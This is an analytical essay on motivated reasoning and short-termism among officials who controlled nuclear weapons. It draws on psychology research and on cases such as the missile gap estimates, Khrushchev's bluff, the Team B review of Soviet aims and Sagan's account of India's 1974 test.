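# Motivated Reasoning and Short-Termism in the Government of Catastrophic Technologies

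## What motivated reasoning and short-termism mean, and how to recognise them in the record

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. Short-termism is giving too little weight to consequences that come after one has left office. Both are ordinary failings, but they are most dangerous in people who control a catastrophic technology, meaning one that could kill very large numbers of people if it were used, had an accident or spread. Of these technologies, nuclear weapons, nuclear reactors and biological weapons have the longest record.

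Either failing is hard to diagnose from documents. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was unlikely to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction unless provoked. In March 2003 President George W. Bush told Americans that terrorists armed by Iraq could one day kill hundreds of thousands of people. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) cites the estimate to show that the administration's claims had no evidence behind them. Yet Bush's statement does not strictly contradict the estimate, since unlikely things can happen. An unnamed official later told ABC News that the administration had not lied and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Bush may have lied, believed what suited him, made a mistake, or refused to risk other people's lives.

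### How people reason their way to a wanted conclusion

The standard psychological account comes from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and draw it only if they find enough. This produces an "illusion of objectivity", because each step looks sound to them and they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. But when they face strong arguments they cannot answer, people often accept conclusions they dislike.

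In one of Kunda's experiments, subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risk as minor. In an older study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study they disliked, on respectable grounds such as small samples and missing controls. Both groups' views also became more extreme.

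Critics in the 1970s reasonably argued that this kind of result could reflect prior beliefs rather than motives. A supporter of the death penalty may doubt a hostile study only because it seems implausible given what they already believe. Kunda conceded that most of the experiments on how people judge research were open to this reading. The caffeine study tried to rule it out by comparing women with men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine and differed only in having no personal stake in the finding. The few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs got much the same results as those who did not, which is decent evidence for motive in the laboratory, though an archive rarely offers a comparable control group.

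Two further findings are especially relevant to officials. People asked to estimate the chance that a car in an incident was green usually ignore how common green cars are, but subjects told to answer as the green car company's lawyer used that frequency when it helped their side. Taking on a role apparently led people to look for a helpful rule, though Kunda allowed that they may only have been thinking harder. Subjects who were told they would have to justify their judgements to others reasoned with less bias if they learned this before seeing the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards.

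### From individuals to states

In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83), Robert Jervis described four barriers that keep leaders from seeing other states accurately. Three are cognitive and don't depend on what leaders wish were true, while the fourth comes from emotion. The first cognitive barrier is overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right figure, it does so about 75 per cent of the time. People also fit new information to what they already believe, and they avoid seeing trade-offs. For example, those who wanted a ban on nuclear tests thought that the health hazards of testing were high, that more tests would bring little military benefit and that a treaty would lead to further agreements. Their opponents disagreed on all three counts, even though the answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

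In *Between Peace and War* (1981), a study of international crises, Richard Ned Lebow put more weight on motive. He argued that leaders who provoke dangerous confrontations mostly do so because strategic or domestic trouble seems to leave them no choice, and that the same pressure leads them to believe the adversary will back down. A threat does not work well on a leader who needs to believe it is empty. Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later distinguished unmotivated biases, which come from the limits of the human mind, from motivated ones, which come from needs and fears. Most scholars of the subject now use this distinction.

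Stalin's conduct in 1941 fits both Lebow's account and Kunda's. Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, recounts that Stalin disregarded evidence of the coming German attack partly because he suspected that British warnings were a trick to draw him into the war. That suspicion was plausible, but Stalin had also arranged the pact with Germany two years earlier, and preparing for an attack would have meant admitting that he had been naive.

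The distinction is also hard to draw in one's own thinking. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls his early inclination to criticise President Eisenhower for neglecting American military strength, and wonders whether it came from a wish to join fellow Democrats in finding fault with Republicans.

### Deception, honest error and justified caution

Deception is saying or implying what one knows to be false, or hiding what one knows to be true. In motivated reasoning, the speaker believes the convenient claim. The boundary is blurred in practice, and an official who avoids asking for a study because of what it might find is somewhere between deception and motivated reasoning.

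An honest error is a wrong judgement that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Hindsight makes such errors hard to recognise, because the overlooked evidence now stands out. Jervis points out that many facts usually supported the conclusion that turned out wrong, and that the people who turned out right had also ignored or explained away evidence that did not suit them. Missing a clue is therefore weak evidence that an analyst's reasoning was motivated.

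Justified caution can look like exaggeration. A defence planner who cannot rule out a hidden enemy force can reasonably prepare for one, as long as the planner describes the force as a possibility. Kaufmann calls this "ordinary conservatism".

Inside a government these categories mix. Politicisation means bending intelligence or scientific advice to fit a policy or a political interest. It can be direct, as when a leader demands a particular finding or appoints people who will supply it, though Rovner found few clear cases of direct pressure. In indirect politicisation, leaders hint at what they want to hear, and analysts worried about their careers supply it. The leader may then be deceiving the public while the analyst sincerely finds the required conclusion plausible.

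### Four signs, and why none is proof

Nobody can ask the dead what they believed, so a diagnosis of motivated reasoning or short-termism has to rest on the evidence they left. Four kinds of evidence are useful.

Private records may contradict public statements or give a different reason for a decision. In 1947, for example, a memo at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) justified keeping papers on human experiments secret by citing the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. Such mismatches are mainly evidence of deception, because people who have persuaded themselves tend to write in private what they say in public. But a memo's author may not speak for the minister who made the public statement, views can change within a month, and officials may stay silent for other reasons. Eisenhower knew that the "missile gap" of the 1960 election did not exist and, in Rovner's account, kept quiet to protect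 his sources.

Officials may also scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, as participants did in the death-penalty experiment. In an archive, this shows up in drafts, in requests for further review, and in which sources were checked again. But extra scrutiny is not always a sign of bias, because surprising claims deserve a second look. Jervis quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose laboratory results contradicted the laws of nature "at every hour" and who attributed this to experimental error, since research would otherwise be impossible. A dispute at the CIA in the 1980s was ambiguous in the same way. Robert Gates, then a deputy director, edited analyses closely and sent many back. He said the work was sloppy, while some analysts thought only hawkish papers were getting through. To judge between them, one would have to know whether hawkish papers came back with as many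 corrections as the others.

A third sign is that errors lean toward the estimator's interest. Honest mistakes on a number of unrelated questions should fall on both sides of the truth, so a long run on one side needs explaining. We can infer almost nothing from one mistake, and even a run can have a mundane cause. Allan Pinkerton, who gathered intelligence for the Union general George McClellan in the American Civil War, kept raising his estimate of the Confederate force facing McClellan. This suited McClellan, who did not want to advance, and Pinkerton had ambitions that McClellan's favour could serve. But Pinkerton's method of counting was bad enough to have produced the error by itself. An agency whose job is to warn also has a legitimate reason to lean high if a missed attack would do more harm than a false alarm.

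The last sign is that an error persists after correction, though this is also where the cognitive explanation is strongest. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli analysts held to what they called the Concept, which was that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Front-line commanders sent warnings from 24 September, but Israel took its first steps toward mobilisation only on 5 October, the day before the invasion. Rovner attributes the failure to analysts and policymakers trusting each other too much, and notes that wishful thinking can contribute to this kind of harmony. But faith in a well-placed Egyptian source, together with people's usual reluctance to revise their beliefs, may account for most of the failure.

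Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so they are persuasive only when several appear in the same case. The Iraq estimates show why one sign is not enough. The historian John Prados noticed that the CIA's language about Iraqi weapons grew much more ominous after 2001 although the agency had little new information, and he inferred pressure from above. Rovner points out that the language could also have changed because analysts had little to go on except Hussein's past behaviour after UN inspectors left in 1998. Rovner does conclude that American and British leaders pressed their agencies for firmer findings than the data allowed, but bases that conclusion on a much longer case study.

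Kunda suggests that a better way to test whether a wish is affecting judgement is to give the same evidence to people with opposite wishes, or to give evidence pointing in opposite directions to people with the same wish. Such comparisons occasionally arise by accident in history, for instance when two armed services competing for funding study the same photographs.

### Threat inflation and short-termism

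Threat inflation means presenting a danger from a rival as greater than the evidence supports. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes a definition by Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, in which the standard is what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann gives four marks, any one of which is enough: claims beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible; worst-case assertions on a range of largely unrelated questions; double standards for evidence; and circular argument, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons. Threat inflation need not involve lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* describes how American leaders often inflate threats by abusing worst-case scenarios. All these definitions are weak in relying on disinterested experts, because most people who know enough to judge secret weapons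 programmes work for someone with a stake in the answer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has itself long opposed large American military commitments.

Short-termism differs from motivated reasoning in that it need not involve a false belief. A minister may know that a store of radioactive waste will leak in forty years and still spend the money on something voters will notice before the next election. The minister benefits from the delay, and a successor has to deal with the leak. Some discounting of the future is reasonable, since distant forecasts are uncertain and later generations may have better tools. It becomes short-termism when the weight an official gives to a future harm depends on who will be in office when it happens. The two faults reinforce each other. An official who would rather not act now has a reason to believe the later harm will be small, and can usually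 find an argument for that belief if the harm is far enough away.

### The weapons and the institutions

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from splitting heavy atoms, and the one dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light atoms, are far more powerful. The first American test of one, in 1952, had the force of about 10 million tons. Aircraft carried the early weapons and took hours to reach their targets. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in 1957, takes about half an hour.

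With no reliable defence against such weapons, governments turned to deterrence. In Jervis's account, one state deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for an act outweighs the expected gain. If G is the gain, H the harm from the punishment and p the chance that the punishment follows, deterrence holds when p × H is greater than G. The adversary estimates all three, so deterrence depends on each side's judgement of the other. In a separate essay, Jervis warned that misperception could make very dangerous policies look safe, or make war seem inevitable and striking first seem the only way to limit the destruction.

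Nuclear weapons also did harm without a war. Fallout is radioactive material that settles to the ground after an explosion, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, but in that time it can pass from grass to cows to milk and collect in a child's thyroid gland. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half, and the body stores it in bone.

From 1947 to 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear warheads, oversaw the test programme, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated the safety of all this work. Any serious hazard an AEC official found was therefore a problem for the AEC's own programme. Congress eventually broke up the commission and gave promotion and regulation to separate agencies.

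Judgements about foreign weapons appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which give the US intelligence agencies' agreed view on a question and record any dissents. Rovner reports that the former CIA officer Harold Ford regarded NIEs as the agencies' most authoritative product, while other observers doubt that they have much influence on policy. The agencies often reach consensus by weakening the conclusions and moving disagreements into footnotes, which lets policymakers pick whichever view is convenient. The footnotes are the valuable part for historians, because they show how analysts at different agencies interpreted the same evidence.

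## How fear inflated estimates of a rival's weapons

The United States has more than once built weapons to match a rival's force that turned out not to exist. The best-documented cases followed much the same sequence, no step of which requires anyone to lie. Officials lacked evidence about the rival's programme, then an event frightened them. Analysts estimated the most that the rival could do, politicians and military officers quoted whichever estimates suited them, and the government paid for a build-up.

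Fear of a German atomic bomb is the earliest and most innocent case. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was working for the Nazi government. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme like the Manhattan Project, which produced the American bomb. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the head of an intelligence mission called Alsos, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Goudsmit later noted, in an account quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal*, that this was eight months before the first American test. The Allies had made an honest error, because they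 had good reason to think Germany could build a bomb and could not see that it had chosen not to. By the time they discovered the mistake, the Manhattan Project was well advanced and the United States was still at war with Japan.

### The bomber gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new type of bomber that might be able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many bombers as they had flown. Its analysts calculated the Moscow factory's floor space from wartime German photographs, assumed that the plant ran two shifts and would speed up with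 practice, and included a second plant that did not yet exist. In 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years.

The number also fitted American targeting studies, which had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the most important targets in the United States. Analysts assumed that this was the Soviet aim, then treated evidence for a large force as confirmation of it. Kaufmann lists this kind of circular argument among the signs of threat inflation.

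CIA economists under Edward Proctor noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of the Soviet bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. If so, the forecast was about twice what it should have been. The Air Force replied, with some reason, that the sample was small and that 28 planes had flown over Moscow. The historian Tim Naftali said at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviets had flown the same planes round in a loop. Kaplan's book treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

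### Sputnik and the missile estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies now explained the missing bombers by saying that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. They dropped the bomber forecast but kept the belief behind it. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs,'" and retained the figure of 500.

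In November a committee that Eisenhower had appointed to study civil defence and early warning delivered what became known as the Gaither report. The report warned of a coming period in which a surprise missile attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. It was secret, but the *Washington Post* soon described its contents. Nobody in the West, including the committee and its critics, had good information about Soviet missile production.

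The table below shows how the official estimates changed. The main figures come from a November 1968 review by the CIA officer Howard Stoertz, part of the file released as the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Most of the rest come from a once-secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which is also in the collection by Bird and Bird.

| Date of estimate | Period forecast | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
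|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | no dissent | no dissent | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | expected faster growth | no dissent | about 4 |

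The first row counts missiles and the others count launchers, which matter more because a missile can't be fired without one. Even allowing for this difference, the December 1957 estimate was more than a hundred times too high.

### "Could build" and "will build"

The figure of 500 was the number of missiles the Soviet Union could have if it built them as fast as possible. The press and Congress compared it with the number the United States planned to have, which was 65 by 1961 in Kaplan's account. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the two figures were not comparable. The most one country could build will nearly always look alarming next to what another plans to build. The United States could also have built more missiles than it planned to.

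In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets would probably do rather than what they could do. The new method was better, but adopting it in an election year looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing with Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The suspicion was reasonable, since the lower estimate suited the administration.

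The "probable" forecast made in February 1960 was also far too high. Its 140 to 200 launchers were 35 to 50 times the true number. Parkinson and Potter explain that analysts had tied the low end to the output of one factory and the high end to the output of two, so the forecast of Soviet deployment still rested on production capacity. American intelligence later concluded that the Soviets had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it was enormous, needed elaborate launch facilities and used a supercold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. But the Soviets kept testing it, which was the analysts' main evidence, and the analysts sensibly inferred that the Soviets meant to deploy it.

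### No sign of missiles

By 1960 analysts had been looking for Soviet launch sites for more than two years. That spring an interagency group examined about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, rated four others as possible, left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a programme as large as the estimates would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of them.

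The estimators nevertheless concluded, in the words of the CIA review, that missing evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". They were right that it did not prove absence, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Eisenhower had suspended the flights for sixteen months because he hoped for arms control and feared Soviet protests, and flights over the Soviet Union ended for good after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. But partial coverage is much more likely to miss a small force entirely than a large one. If photographs cover a share c of the places where launch sites could be, and a rival has scattered n sites among those places at random, the chance of finding none is (1 − c)ⁿ. With a fifth of the places covered, that chance is 80 per cent for a single site and about 1 per cent for twenty. Real sites are not scattered at random,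 and the Soviets could have put them where the planes had not been, so the true odds were less clear-cut. Still, two years of finding nothing should have counted heavily against hundreds of missiles, even though it was consistent with a handful.

Thomas Lanphier's argument in 1958 shows how a strong expectation can lead someone to dismiss evidence against it. Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. The CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, while Convair considered a missile unready until it had flown at least twenty times. Lanphier told Dulles that the CIA must have missed some tests, since a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles would have done more. The same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, that a country with six tests was not about to deploy hundreds. A committee searched for the extra tests, found none, and suspected that Lanphier's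 sources had been counting shorter-range missiles. Over the following months, Dulles's staff came to believe that the tests were few and the estimate was too high, but they had no other estimate to replace it with.

Others held out longer. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and missiles, gave briefings with photographs of barns and medieval monasteries that might be hiding ICBMs. Kaplan pointed out at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library that a missile hidden in one would have been useless, because it would have had no supply or command facilities nearby.

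### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did much to encourage the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and on another occasion he boasted that its factories were turning them out like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power, according to a passage that the Arms Control Association quotes. CIA analysts who assessed the speeches in June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

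Naftali, who has worked on the Soviet records, argues that Khrushchev was bluffing out of weakness. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided the country was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He planned to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to build, and he feared the Americans would exploit the delay. American analysts found it hard to imagine that he was boasting out of weakness because they assumed that dictators boast when they are strong. The bluff made the Soviet position worse by helping to speed up the American missile programme, which an admission of weakness might well have slowed.

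### What the public heard, and what Kennedy knew

Very few people saw all the estimates. Air Force officers leaked theirs, which were usually the highest, to sympathetic journalists such as Joseph Alsop and to Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was planning to run for president. Symington did not know that the U-2 existed or that other agencies expected far fewer missiles. When officials denied that there was a gap, he and other Democrats assumed the officials were lying or foolish.

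Experts outside the government also relied on inflated estimates. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and used the Air Force's instead. Its analysts tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that the Army and Navy were predicting about 50. In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, published an influential article arguing that American bombers were dangerously vulnerable to surprise attack. Wohlstetter deliberately avoided counting missiles, but Kaplan thinks his argument still depended on the inflated estimates.

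John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* refutes the common claim that he did so because nobody had told him the facts. Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, on subjects including Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that was a question for the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still telling television viewers that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

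Kennedy was not necessarily lying. The official estimate at the time of the briefing was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961, and it had hardly changed by the election, so a candidate who believed it could honestly have worried about a gap. Kennedy's fault was to speak with more confidence than the evidence allowed and to prefer the Air Force's numbers when others were available, which helped the campaign. On a later White House tape, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it himself, as "a patriotic and misguided man".

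### How the estimates came down

Better evidence disproved the missile gap within about a year. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs. Satellite pictures from that summer showed that suspected sites were either not missile sites or only half built. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

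By this time the government had already started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in the years after Sputnik. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many missiles if the Soviets had so few, but the United States still built 1,000 ICBMs, in large part because of domestic politics. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly corrected the record by announcing that the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that this exposure pushed Khrushchev into the confrontations of 1962, which ended in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and wonders why nobody suggested telling Khrushchev privately. Khrushchev might have acted the same way if he had been told privately.

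### How much of it was honest error

The CIA review of 1968 gives the best case for the estimators. Stoertz admitted that they had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but explained that American intelligence could not get through Soviet secrecy and that the United States had too little experience with its own missiles to judge what it did see. The estimators consulted about 40 outside advisers, shared their evidence between agencies and invited dissent. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, was even franker in a draft briefing from February 1961. Kent was confident about how the Soviet missile worked, but called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said that the board would have liked "to pass over it completely".

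Stoertz wrote many of the estimates himself, so he was not a neutral judge. But the review is candid about the size of the error, and the documents mostly support its account. They also let us look for the four signs of motivated reasoning.

The first sign, a conflict between private and public statements, is largely absent. Nothing in these records shows Air Force officers privately doubting the numbers they gave in public. Kent expressed more doubt in his draft than a column of figures conveys, but he meant to use it to brief Congress, so it is poor evidence of concealment.

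Scrutiny of the estimates was uneven. The agencies adopted the forecast of 500 missiles with little argument, while Dulles faced a hostile Senate hearing over the lower figures of 1960. Air Force intelligence did not share its list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee, led by an Air Force colonel, formally asked for it.

The direction of the errors is more telling, because services competing for money were judging the same evidence. A large Soviet force meant more bombers and missiles for the Air Force and less money for the other services. The Air Force generally gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy the lowest. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Honest disagreement probably would not have matched the services' budget interests so closely.

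However, nearly all the estimates were too high, including those from services that would have gained from a low number. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers by the following summer, more than ten times the real figure. Budget interests can explain why the services disagreed, but not an error they shared. Stoertz has a better explanation for that error, which is that everyone lacked evidence and assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a large force as soon as possible.

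The low estimates from the Army and Navy were the best available, but Kaplan reports that officials at the CIA and in the Air Force dismissed them, partly because the two services had an obvious interest in low numbers. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

The agencies differed most clearly on the fourth sign, persistence after correction. CIA analysts lowered their figures slowly from 1958 and cut them sharply once they had the photographs. In June 1961, when the satellites were already operating, the Air Force still forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers by 1966, and it dissented again in September.

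The estimates of 1957 to 1959 therefore look like mostly honest errors, made worse by a belief about Soviet aims that analysts rarely questioned. By early 1960, the slow pace of Soviet missile tests and the photographs showing no deployed missiles justified a much lower estimate than the CIA gave, and caution does not fully explain the difference. The evidence of motivated reasoning is strongest for the Air Force in 1960 and 1961 and for the politicians who relied on its estimates.

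### Team B

During the 1960s, American forecasts of Soviet weapons tended to be too low instead. Wohlstetter examined 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had published between 1962 and 1972, each with a low, a middle and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded what the Soviets deployed, the middle figure did so twice, and the high figure nine times. Such a long run of errors in one direction may be a sign of bias at the CIA. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, thought that analysts felt guilty about the missile gap and did not want to start another arms race.

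Wohlstetter's 1974 article strengthened a campaign already under way. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces complaints about the estimates back to the Johnson administration. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted the agencies to find that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried MIRVs, warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. That finding would have helped justify a missile defence system. The analysts refused, but their director, Richard Helms, made them add compromise wording, and several agencies recorded dissents. A White House aide called the result "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions".

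By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, was asking for people from outside the intelligence agencies to write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. President Ford refused that year and agreed the next. Rovner explains the change by domestic politics. Leaders can ignore intelligence they dislike, but he argues that they are sometimes tempted to bend it because secret intelligence is unusually persuasive in public. This happens when they have committed themselves to a disputed policy, the intelligence contradicts them, and some group is strong enough to threaten their future. In 1975 Ford and most voters supported détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, and the official estimate caused him no trouble. In early 1976 Ronald Reagan challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente. The estimate became an embarrassment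 as Ford began to talk tougher.

Rovner tests this against the idea that governments pressure intelligence agencies when the agencies are weak. The CIA was weakest in the autumn of 1975, when televised Senate hearings were exposing its domestic spying and covert operations, but that November Ford accepted the agency's objections to the rival estimate. Rovner concedes that his own theory fits imperfectly. Leaders usually push intelligence agencies to support their policies, but Ford started a process that undermined a policy he had pursued for two years, and the White House then took little interest in the result. Reagan's challenge probably explains the timing of the rival estimate better than the demand for it, which Pulcini shows was much older.

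The exercise used three outside teams. Two studied Soviet air defence and missile accuracy, and the third, which people usually mean by Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the third team, whose members included Nitze and other well-known critics of détente. They had access to the same secret data as the agencies' analysts. Their task, according to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. This resembles the instruction in Kunda's experiment with the car company's lawyer, and people who set out to make a good case usually find one.

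Pipes and his colleagues argued that government analysts relied too heavily on what satellites and sensors could measure and gave too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote. The analysts filled the gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, but the team argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one. The team also argued that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every kind of force, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

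Some of Team B's specific predictions were wrong. Lawrence Korb, a defence official under Reagan who became a critic of Team B, listed examples in the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. The team expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they deployed 235. By the standards of 1957, this is a small error for a forecast made eight years ahead. The team's claim that the Soviets were working on a hard-to-detect submarine is more worrying, because the team had found no evidence of one. This repeats the reasoning about hidden missiles, with even less evidence.

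The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of outside review in principle but criticised how it was done. The committee found that the technical teams had made useful contributions, but that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. It also blamed the intelligence agencies for sending junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and regretted that someone had leaked a one-sided version to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the experiment camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

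Two other senators defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that an inquiry into why past estimates were too low needed people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar inquiry in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good reason to include critics, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, although an estimate should be judged mainly by its accuracy. Wallop believed that Team B was right, because Soviet military writers had consistently treated nuclear war as something that could be won or lost. A policy journal that reprinted parts of the Team B report in 2025 made a similar argument, and warned that American analysts still engage in mirror-imaging, the assumption that rivals think as they do.

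Wallop asked the right question, and his answer was partly right. Published Soviet doctrine did say that the task of the armed forces was to win, and analysts who explained Soviet forces only by deterrence were leaving something out. But military officers in most countries plan to win. RAND strategists had also worked on how to fight a nuclear war, which was poor evidence that American presidents wanted one. Team B found "no evidence" that Soviet leaders were ready to cut military spending to raise living standards, although Khrushchev had decided to do this in 1959, when American fears were near their height. Khrushchev's successors had since built up their forces very quickly, so the team had good reason to be suspicious, but not to be certain. The Soviet Union did not try to exploit nuclear superiority from 1980 to 1983, though one could argue that American rearmament prevented it from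 doing so.

There is no sign that the members of Team B disbelieved what they wrote. Most had held these views for years, which is why the board wanted them on the team. The team's selection and instructions were politicised, but its members could reason sincerely from that starting point.

Korb also cites a 1989 review that found the CIA's own annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. If Wohlstetter's count for the 1960s is also right, the agencies' estimates went from far too high to too low and back to too high, and each error helped cause the next.

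## How elections, agency interests and prestige shaped weapons decisions

Inflated estimates can explain why a government builds too many weapons, but they explain less about why officials who share an estimate rush into one option and never examine another. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996), compares three explanations. In the security explanation, states build nuclear weapons to protect themselves from foreign threats, especially nuclear ones. In the domestic politics explanation, the weapons serve particular groups, usually scientists in state laboratories, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who want votes. These groups use foreign threats to push for a weapon they already want. In the norms explanation, having a weapon or giving one up symbolizes a country's modernity and identity, so prestige matters as much as defence.

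Sagan thought most scholars accepted the security explanation too easily. Much of their evidence was what leaders said about their own motives, and leaders like to say they acted for the nation. The rest was the timing of decisions, but a historian who knows that a country built a bomb can nearly always find an earlier threat that seems to explain it.

India is Sagan's best example of domestic politics driving a nuclear weapons decision. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. American intelligence thought India could test one by 1967 or 1968, but India waited until 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their plans, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test. Support for Gandhi's government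 had fallen to a record low, and it rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that this does not prove domestic politics drove the decision, because Gandhi asked no questions at the critical meetings and never explained her reasons.

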